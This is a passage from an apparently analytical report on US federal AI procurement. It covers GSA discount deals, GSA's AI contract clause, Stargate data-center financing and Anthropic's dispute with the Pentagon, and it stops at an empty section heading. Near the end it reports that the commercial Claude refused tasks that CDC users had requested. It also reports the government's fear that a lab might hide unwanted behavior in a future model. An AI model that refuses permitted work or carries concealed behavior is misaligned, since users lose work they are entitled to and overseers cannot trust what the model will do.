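The 50 and 40 percent discounts don't show which product is cheaper, because each lab sets its own list prices. The federal government may not have the best price for Claude. In July 2026 California announced a 50 percent discount for its departments, according to the California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026). The state and federal discounts may not cover the same products, but the comparison casts some doubt on whether pooling federal demand gets the lowest price.

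Anthropic estimated that its new agreement could save the government $1 billion. If all of that comes from the 40 percent discount, public bodies would have to buy $2.5 billion of Claude services at list prices and pay Anthropic $1.5 billion, more than seven times the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon agreement. The estimate is Anthropic's own and depends on sales it hopes to make, but it shows why a lab would give its product away for a year.

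### An example of the move to metered use

This example assumes an agency with 5,000 employees and a token price of $5 per million at list, or $3 after a 40 percent discount. It also assumes that an ordinary employee, who asks for summaries and drafts, uses 1 million tokens a month, and that a heavy user, who runs coding agents for much of the day, uses 50 million.

| Arrangement | Cost per year |
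|---|---|
| Nominal OneGov fee | $1 |
| ChatGPT's earlier Schedule price of $191 per user | $955,000 |
| Metered, with 5,000 ordinary users | $180,000 |
| Metered, with 4,500 ordinary and 500 heavy users | $1,062,000 |
| Metered, with the 500 heavy users doubling their use | $1,962,000 |

Metering is inexpensive for an agency whose staff only ask occasional questions. But in the fourth row, a tenth of the staff account for about 85 percent of the bill, and if they double their use, the bill rises by $900,000 without the agency hiring anyone or signing anything. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, has described the same pattern in real organizations, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Gartner, another research firm, says vendors are not open about how they count and bill tokens, which makes budgeting even harder.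 GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and check their consumption regularly.

### Conditions on civilian purchases

The cheap offers came with a political condition. In July 2025 Trump signed an order against what the administration calls "woke AI". When GSA added the three labs to the Schedule the following month, Josh Gruenbaum, then head of its purchasing arm, said federally procured AI "must prioritize truth and accuracy over ideological agendas". GSA had stated this as policy but had not yet made it a standard contract clause.

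GSA's first draft of a clause covered much more than ideology. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), is dated February 2026, and GSA published it on March 6, shortly after the administration's break with Anthropic. According to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause* (2026), a supplier would have given the government an irrevocable license to use its AI "for any lawful Government purpose", and the AI could not have refused a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Companies on the Schedule would have had 60 days to accept or lose their place. GSA was thus proposing to extend the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term to civilian AI purchases and to ban the trained refusals that might get around it.

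Suppliers objected strongly. Their complaints included the clause's breadth, its ban on foreign AI components and the unlimited license (Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). GSA's second draft, in June, dropped the license (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*). The draft still required models to be "neutral, nonpartisan" tools and barred suppliers from introducing ideological bias through training data or instructions to the model.

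The final clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It drops most of the language on ideology and instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Suppliers may not train their models on government data without permission. They must also tell the government within seven days of any change that materially increases bias or weakens a model's safety guardrails. Contracting officers can add the clause to existing contracts, as MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* notes.

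The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend the model's use at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. The clause also still overrides a supplier's commercial terms where they conflict, as Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) points out. Without the "any lawful Government purpose" license, however, the clause contains much less that could conflict with a lab's usage policy. GSA issued the clause as a temporary departure from its regulations and plans a formal rulemaking later, so the terms could change again.

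Suppliers did better against GSA than some labs have done against the Pentagon. GSA consulted in public on a clause that affected a large part of the software industry, so it received more than 75 comments in the summer round alone, whereas a lab negotiating a classified contract has to object privately and on its own.

### How agencies dropped Claude and took it back

In late February 2026, after Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Trump told every federal agency to "immediately cease" using the company's products. The dispute was with the Pentagon, but civilian agencies lost Claude too. GSA removed Anthropic from the Schedule. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) disabled Claude, which it had rolled out to its workforce only in December. The Food and Drug Administration began moving its chatbot, Elsa, from Claude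 to Gemini.

*U.S. Government publicly reactivates pilot for Anthropic's Claude* (Poulson, 2026) traces a Claude pilot that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began on February 23 and canceled on March 11. A week before the cancellation, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said publicly that Anthropic had "made mistakes" in its dealings with the Pentagon. A federal judge later blocked the government-wide ban. The government reactivated Anthropic's status as a contractor on June 12, and the FCC signed a new $1 order for the same pilot on July 8.

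By October, GSA was promoting its expanded deal with Anthropic, although in September an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's separate designation of the company as a supply-chain risk (Business Today, 2026).

Anthropic lost little immediate revenue from the civilian ban, since the FCC pilot, for example, was worth a dollar. But it lost several months in which competitors could win over the same users. A lab's civilian business can therefore suffer because of a military dispute, which gives the government more leverage than a defense contract alone would. The government was far from united, however. GSA was renewing with Anthropic while the Pentagon was fighting it in court, and the government can't hold a bloc of labs together unless its agencies act together. They did so in March, on the president's order, and stopped only when a judge intervened.

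### Savings, choice and lock-in

HHS offers the clearest evidence of lock-in so far. In October 2026, with the dollar offer about to expire, it announced that it would buy Claude without a competition. According to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), the department argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summarization and data analysis. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, read this as an admission of dependence. She thought the department had described fairly general chatbot services and wanted to avoid the trouble of switching.

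The department replied that the award was a six-month bridge to keep vital services running while it arranged a longer-term contract. Tillipman thought this explanation made matters worse, because the end date had been public and HHS could have prepared for it. David Timm, a government contracts lawyer, objected in FedScoop's *HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions* that HHS had already managed to "muddle through" without Claude during the ban, presumably with other models.

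Timm's point weakens the department's legal case, but it also slightly eases concerns about lock-in. If a large department can lose a chatbot almost overnight and keep working, it can switch suppliers, even if it would prefer not to. That may change as agencies replace chatbots with integrated agents, which are much harder to replace.

GSA denies that OneGov creates lock-in. It says agencies choose their own products and must still obtain quotes and follow the usual ordering rules. Its new clause also covers data portability and planning for the end of a contract, according to The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). These protections are worth having, but competition among four products priced at a dollar or less doesn't show which is good value, and a fair competition later is difficult if everyone at an agency already has one supplier's product.

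Below-cost prices can also keep out competitors that can't afford to match them. Perplexity, a smaller AI company, matched them at $0.25 per agency, but a firm without wealthy investors would find it hard to serve a whole department for a year at that price. GSA's list therefore includes a range of vendors, but only those that can absorb a large loss.

The savings are harder to judge. ExecutiveGov's *GSA, Anthropic Expand OneGov Claude Agreement* (2026) reports that by late October GSA claimed more than $1.8 billion in savings for OneGov as a whole, about $1.6 billion of it from AI deals. About a month earlier the AI figure had been $1.4 billion, and GSA's announcement did not explain how it calculated that figure. A $191 annual subscription for each of 3.5 million employees would cost about $670 million, so $1.4 billion would buy two for each employee. Agencies would never have bought that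 many at full price. If GSA is counting the list price of everything it made available, the true saving is much smaller.

The trials let agencies compare several products before paying much for any of them. HHS now plans to put several suppliers on one purchasing agreement and have them compete for its orders. It has given itself six months to set this up and will pay Anthropic in the meantime.

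## Stargate and government help with data centers

Stargate is a private program to build data centers for OpenAI. President Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, alongside OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, Oracle founder Larry Ellison, and Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Fortune (2025) reported that the partners planned to start with $100 billion and reach $500 billion over four years.

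Stargate is not a procurement contract. The government didn't order any computing power from it, and OpenAI's Pentagon and GSA deals are separate. Most of the government's help has been with permits, land and diplomacy, but it has gone much further in Ohio, where it is arranging the money for a giant power plant to serve an OpenAI campus.

### Ownership and funding

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists four initial shareholders: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Son as chairman. The US government held no shares. According to Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025), SoftBank would raise part of the first $100 billion as debt from outside lenders. Axios also noted that the venture made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft's data centers. At its launch, Stargate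 therefore arguably gave OpenAI more independence from its largest investor without tying it financially to the state.

The name soon covered a looser set of projects. By September 2025, SoftBank (2025) described Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform". OpenAI is often a tenant at these sites, and other companies own the buildings or the chips. A government could therefore take a financial stake in Stargate by investing in a landlord or a power supplier, without buying shares in OpenAI.

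### Permits and federal land

Trump's endorsement was the government's first contribution. It surely helped with publicity, but it didn't bring cheap loans, as the partners later discovered.

An executive order of July 23, 2025 directed the Commerce Department to arrange loans, grants, tax incentives or similar support for "qualifying projects", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). These include data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with related energy, chip and networking projects. The order also directed agencies to speed up environmental reviews and revoked a Biden administration order that, in the White House's account, would have burdened data centers on federal land with diversity and climate requirements.

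Any frontier lab's large data centers would pass the 100-megawatt test, so the order as written doesn't favor OpenAI. But it also lets the secretaries of defense, the interior, commerce and energy select other projects, so officials have some freedom to choose whom to help. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond cautioned in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that many of the changes would first require new regulations, a slow process that would probably lead to lawsuits.

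The Energy Department had been preparing to offer its own land since April 2025, when it asked companies for advice on building AI infrastructure there, as the law firm Pillsbury notes. It named 16 possible sites at the same time. Some are former nuclear facilities, which tend to have a lot of space and strong grid connections. The list included the former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, in southern Ohio, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*.

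### The dispute over a federal backstop

On October 27, 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to the White House science office about the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a tax credit for American chip manufacturing. He asked for it to be expanded to cover AI servers, data centers and grid components, Business Day (2025) reported. Lehane argued that this would "lower the effective cost of capital" and "de-risk early investment". He also proposed grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans and loan guarantees, including for suppliers of materials such as copper and electrical steel, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

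The letter attracted little attention until early November, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, spoke publicly of a federal "backstop", a promise to cover lenders' losses if a borrower can't pay. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes her as suggesting a government guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". Within hours, Friar wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was "not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments" and that her choice of word had muddied the point.

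David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, replied on November 6 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He wrote that the country had at least five major frontier model companies, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the government would concentrate on making permits and power generation easier. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) cited other officials, speaking anonymously, who said that a backstop was not under consideration. Altman also wrote on November 6 that OpenAI did "not have or want government guarantees" for its data centers, in a statement that Tom's Hardware reproduced. The next day he called the tax credit "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI".

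Altman's distinction is fair, because if OpenAI failed, a guarantee would pass its lenders' losses to taxpayers and a tax credit would not. But the credit would still have been a subsidy, with OpenAI or its landlords among the main beneficiaries. OpenAI's request was also close to what the government had already offered in its July order, which mentioned loans and grants for data centers. Sacks's refusal to rescue a failed company did not rule out such subsidies.

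In her letter to Sacks and the White House science office, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, still suspected that OpenAI was deliberately trying to "entangle itself with the federal government and the broader economy" until the government had to step in (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). She noted that the company had also asked for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a law for strengthening industries important to national defense. OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of the year.

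Warren offered no direct evidence of such a strategy, but the danger she described could exist even if nobody intended it. Sacks was thinking of OpenAI as one lab among five, but it is also the tenant of several of the country's largest construction projects. If it failed, it would stop paying rent to the companies that had borrowed heavily to build for it. The government might find that much harder to ignore than the loss of one lab, so his promise is less believable for OpenAI than for a small lab.

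### The Ohio campus

OpenAI eventually got a backstop from the chipmaker Nvidia. On August 17, 2026, it announced a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at Portsmouth, now called the PORTS-Pike Technology Campus. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) The owner and operator will be SB Energy, a SoftBank company in which OpenAI had invested $500 million that January.

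Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains how the guarantee works. If OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses its rent, the owner looks for another tenant or a buyer. Nvidia then generally pays the difference between what the owner recovers and a guaranteed minimum value. The agreement caps Nvidia's obligations at $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts, and OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out. In return for the guarantee, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI computing equipment. The arrangement makes OpenAI more dependent on Nvidia, but taxpayers don't guarantee the lease.

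The government helps with land and the power supply. In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that it was leasing federal land at Portsmouth to an SB Energy affiliate, which would pay to speed up the cleanup of the old uranium plant. SB Energy also promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission equipment. The same announcement included $33.3 billion of Japanese funding for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired power.

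That money comes from a trade deal. Japan pledged to finance up to $550 billion of projects in the United States, and in return the US capped tariffs on most Japanese imports at 15 percent. Power Magazine's *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant* describes the procedure:

1. A committee chaired by the commerce secretary recommends projects, and the president chooses among them.
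2. The US sets up a separate company for each project and controls it.
3. Japan has at least 45 business days to decide whether to provide the money. If it declines, the US can raise tariffs and take a larger share of the profits.
4. The two governments split the project's cash flows equally until Japan has recovered its money with interest. After that, the US receives 90 percent.

If the Ohio plant costs $33.3 billion, Japan would recover its money, ignoring interest, once the plant had paid out $66.6 billion. By then the US would also have received $33.3 billion without having put up the capital, and it would collect $9 of every $10 after that. A SoftBank spokesperson said Japan would invest while the US built and owned the infrastructure, according to Switchgear Magazine's *Japan funds $33 B power campus in US*, which relied on a report by Cleveland.com. CSIS's *Trade Deals and a New Chapter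 for American Nuclear?* says such project companies can be governed by the US "or its designees", so a private company may run the plant.

In October 2026, Tim Walsh, an assistant energy secretary, said that no public dollars were involved, according to WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*. The plant's capital is Japanese, but the government obtained it by offering lower tariffs and will share in the proceeds. Local taxpayers may also contribute. Pike County (2026) proposed, in draft terms dated November 18, to exempt the data center buildings from property tax for 15 years in exchange for up to $1.5 billion in payments. The county was still seeking public comments and had no final agreement.

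The Ohio plan therefore gives the government a financial interest in an OpenAI project, though the government owns no part of OpenAI. If OpenAI left, the plant would lose its main customer. It could sell the electricity to the regional grid instead, but probably for less than an AI company that needs power quickly would pay. This is a much weaker commitment than a loan guarantee, but it gives the government a reason to want OpenAI to stay in business.

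The government is also trying to speed up the campus's environmental reviews. In June 2026 it accepted the project into FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal permits and publishes deadlines for them. In August, Heatmap's *Trump to Permit Largest-Ever Gas Project in Just 7 Months* (2026) reported that the administration intended to permit the gas project within seven months. FAST-41 doesn't waive any environmental laws, and it doesn't bind Ohio. In July, the state's environmental agency reportedly found a water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information. A separate state board must approve both the power plant and a 50-mile transmission line.

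### The build-out in late 2026

Stargate began in Abilene, Texas. In September 2025 the partners added five US sites and said they had planned nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment. Planned capacity can be years away from use. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), summarizing a review by Data Center Knowledge, said in July that the organizers had yet to prove they could build working infrastructure on that scale.

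The projects below are at very different stages. The details of the New Mexico site come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, and those of the Shackelford County site from Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*.

| Site | Main partner | Planned size | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage Data Centers | 2.6 GW of on-site gas power | Under construction; Texas permitted the full gas plant in November 2026 |
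| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | 1.2 GW | Lease signed in January 2026 |
| New Mexico | Oracle, which owns the chips | Computing power equal to 5.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by late 2028, as Epoch AI projects | Under construction |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy and Nvidia | 8 GW of computing | First 0.8 GW due in 2028, the rest by 2032 |
| North-East England | Nscale and Nvidia | 8,000 chips at first, later 31,000 | OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 |

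Stargate has been difficult to finance. JPMorgan Chase had trouble finding buyers for $38 billion of construction debt tied to campuses in Texas and Wisconsin (Kimani, 2026, *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub*). Banks spent more than six months trying to sell the loans and had to accept a discount because investors were wary of buildings with a single AI tenant. In July, the rating agency S&P cut Oracle, which leases those campuses, to one notch above junk. Investors would probably have accepted the debt on easier terms if they had believed that the government was backing Stargate.

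Political support hasn't kept every project abroad going either. The American government can do little about Britain's high electricity prices, which OpenAI blamed, along with uncertain regulation, when it paused Stargate UK. OpenAI said it would resume the project when conditions were right for long-term investment.

### Help for other companies

The Energy Department has offered similar help to developers with no known tie to OpenAI. In October 2026, it announced a $100 billion private project at another former uranium plant, in Paducah, Kentucky. The investment firm Brookfield will build a 1.8-gigawatt data center campus there, and the utility company NextEra will supply the power.

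NextEra also has agreements for three federally backed power hubs with about 16.5 gigawatts of gas generation in total, according to The Vanguard USA's *Japan, Korea fund 16.5 GW NextEra gas for AI hubs*. Japan is helping to fund hubs in Texas and Pennsylvania, and South Korea is helping to fund one beside a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Encinal, Texas. By late October, NextEra hadn't reported signing any buyers for the power. Any lab could in principle become a customer, including one that had fallen out with the Pentagon, though the government might object.

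The other labs have found some of their power privately. Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators in late September 2026 for about $3.4 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI*. By then, Anthropic had been shut out of defense work for months. SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has proposed a $24 billion gas plant and computing center in Texas. The project still needed approval when Cybernews described it in November.

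The government's policy is general, but OpenAI has received the most visible help under it. OpenAI had a very large project ready at the right moment and a partner, SoftBank, well placed to benefit from a trade deal with Japan. That could explain its lead even if no official decided to favor it. Still, the president personally selects the projects that Japan and the US fund together, so a company that wants its project chosen has good reason to stay on friendly terms with him.

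### What the government could withdraw

The US government probably couldn't halt OpenAI's data centers in most places by withdrawing support, which suggests that the company hasn't merged with the state in any practical sense. The Shackelford County campus, for example, runs on a private lease, private gas engines and a state permit. Texas showed that it can hold up such projects when it stopped approving gas plants for data centers for two months in 2026. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised another pause after she takes office in January 2027, but she acknowledges that she can't stop data centers that already have permits.

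The federal government has much more power over the Ohio campus. It could slow the remaining permits or try to end the lease on the federal land. It is unclear how much damage losing the lease would do, because OpenAI says the campus spans private and federal land, while the federal permitting record describes two data center buildings on about 1,300 private acres. The first 800 megawatts should be fairly safe from a dispute over the gas plant because they can draw largely on the existing grid.

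OpenAI also needs the new power plants. If the president held back the Japanese money, SB Energy would have to find tens of billions of dollars elsewhere or build a far smaller campus. OpenAI (2026) says it will pay only as completed capacity becomes available, so it wouldn't owe rent on buildings that never opened. But losing its largest planned source of computing power while its competitors kept building would seriously threaten its growth, though not the data centers it already uses.

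The threat may be greatest when the presidency changes hands. Inside Climate News' *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* cites a calculation by Ric O'Connell, who runs the electricity research group GridLab, that the plant would cost $3,586 per kilowatt, two to three times the price of a comparable plant two years earlier. He expects it to be "scaled way down or killed" once Trump leaves office. Susan Tierney, an energy consultant and former regulator, finds it hard to imagine the plant being finished by January 2029. If they are right, OpenAI will need the goodwill of at least two administrations to get all its planned power.

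## Anthropic's refusal and the supply-chain-risk designation

Anthropic is the only one of the four labs known to have kept refusing the Pentagon's terms, so its case is the best evidence of the consequences of refusal. In February 2026 it declined to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Within a week, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems.

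Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for speaking out. In September, an appeals court in Washington ruled that the Pentagon could lawfully exclude Anthropic. The rulings concern different laws, and both are in force.

### How the talks broke down

Much of what outsiders know about the negotiations comes from the California case, in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the evidence in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and its security agency cleared Anthropic to support top secret projects after 18 months of vetting.

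Anthropic gave these customers looser terms than it gave the public, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". Lin found that the Pentagon hadn't treated those two limits as a security risk before the dispute.

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic was discussing how to offer Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two.

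On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made this demand a general rule. In a memo on the department's AI strategy, he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The heading of this part ended "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The rule presumably made an exception for Anthropic much harder to grant than when the talks began.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Lin described these exchanges as respectful. Both sides were less restrained in public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying he wouldn't use models that "won't allow you to fight wars".

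Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. Anthropic's head of policy described the meeting to the court, and the government hasn't disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He also said the department's many other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term.

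Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because a designation treats the company as a danger to national security, while using the Act would have treated it as essential.

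The threat of compulsion was arguably worse for Anthropic's independence than losing the government as a customer, because Anthropic would have had to give up its own rules and supply the government on the government's terms. Hegseth never carried out this threat, so neither court had to decide whether the law would have let him.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. Trump announced his ban the next afternoon, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline. The government took four separate measures against the company:

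| Date | Measure | Effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump's post on Truth Social | Told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| February 27 | Hegseth's post on X | Told the military's contractors, suppliers and partners to end all commercial activity with Anthropic | Lin blocked it, and the government concedes that no law authorized it |
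| March 3 | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from purchases for national security systems | Lin blocked it |
| March 3 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Excluded Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | In force, because the appeals court upheld it |

Michael was still negotiating after the designations. On March 4 he sent Amodei a revised draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days.

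### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei gave a different reason for each exception. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and said that Anthropic had concluded this from training and testing the model. In his public statement he referred to the limits of "today's technology", so a more reliable model could in principle remove this objection.

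His objection to surveillance was mainly about the law. He wrote that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. One such gap is that agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers. Better models would make this problem worse, because they could infer more from the same data. Anthropic might therefore one day accept autonomous weapons and still refuse mass surveillance.

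Anthropic also said that removing the limits would betray its founding purpose. But Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

### Why the Pentagon insisted

Michael made the Pentagon's case in a four-page memo dated March 2. He argued that by restricting the military beyond what the law requires, Anthropic was trying to give itself "an operational veto". He later explained that at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines.

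The Pentagon's best practical argument is that a commander under attack can't wait for a software company to respond, and that even a narrow restriction may be hard to interpret in the middle of a battle. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage limits.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how the military used Claude in one operation. The executive had raised the matter with a software vendor, and Michael didn't identify any attempt to stop the use. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use. According to Adevărul, Claude was reportedly used in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but Lin's order doesn't name the operation the executive questioned or show whether it was this raid.

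The principle behind the Pentagon's position doesn't depend on either incident. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case. The institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war must remain with officials who answer to the president and the public. On this view, a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

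Voters can replace a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic, which is a good reason for the government to buy from another company. It is a weaker reason to punish a company that has offered to leave, because declining to sell a service isn't the same as giving orders to troops.

The Pentagon replies that it can't avoid Anthropic just by canceling its own contract, because its contractors may build Claude into what they sell. Michael made this point on CNBC on November 20, 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a post on a partisan website. He said that weapons developers are the Pentagon's supply chain, so a model they can't use for weapons is a risk to that chain. But he described Anthropic's terms as ruling out all weapons development and battlefield management, which is far broader than the two limits in the court record. He may have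 been thinking of the restrictions Anthropic had offered to drop.

Michael had also warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. But once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what the military asks it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. In the lawsuit, the government offered no evidence to the contrary and later told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern".

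The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might hide unwanted behavior in a future model. Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model, so testing might miss such behavior. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other lab's, so its distrust was mainly of the company rather than the product.

The Pentagon has also said that it doesn't intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, neither side wanted those uses at the time, and they were arguing about who would decide later. Any exception for Anthropic would have set a precedent for the other labs.

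### The California ruling

Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. The designation before her relied on section 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 out of concern that a globalized technology industry left military systems open to attack. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden acts, such as slipping malicious code into a product. Anthropic had argued openly about its contract, and she didn't think an American supplier could become an adversary by being stubborn or asking awkward questions.

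She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps the law requires. He had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but his letters to Congress contained no such discussion. The Pentagon's rules called for its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

The judge went further and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in violation of the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

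Lin thought the motive was clear from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote that the risk had increased as the company behaved in a hostile manner "through the press". The Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public. Michael produced the only analysis, one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

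The government argued that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused in silence, and that it wouldn't have kept negotiating if it had wanted to suppress criticism. Lin instead took the continued talks as a sign that officials still wanted a deal and were punishing Anthropic in the meantime for criticizing them in public. When she asked whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment, the government's lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no.

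Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving the company no notice of the allegations and no chance to answer them. Anthropic could easily have cleared up the mistake about remote access, for instance. She ruled against the company on a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her decision does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or keep using it.

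### The Washington ruling

The other designation used section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to it go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in how the military obtains AI during a war.

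The same three judges upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a company can manipulate its product without a bad motive. Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority counted this training as manipulation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

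Katsas gave two reasons for thinking the risk was real. Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, and a disagreement over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure what the model would do. He worried that a critical defense system using Claude might "fail to engage", MeriTalk reported.

The first of these reasons looks weak given the evidence in the California case. The refusals that the government repeatedly cited there happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. Those refusals are little evidence of how Claude Gov would behave in a weapons system.

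The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It excused the lack of a prior hearing because the matter was urgent, noting that the Iran war began within days of the dispute. It agreed that Anthropic had said things the First Amendment protects and had suffered harm, but found "no causal connection" between the two, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought Hegseth acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term.

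Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's action "spectacular overreach", as Whitford reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* (2026). She wrote that Congress had passed the 2018 law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. She thought lawmakers did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the ruling a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat.

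### Why the courts disagreed

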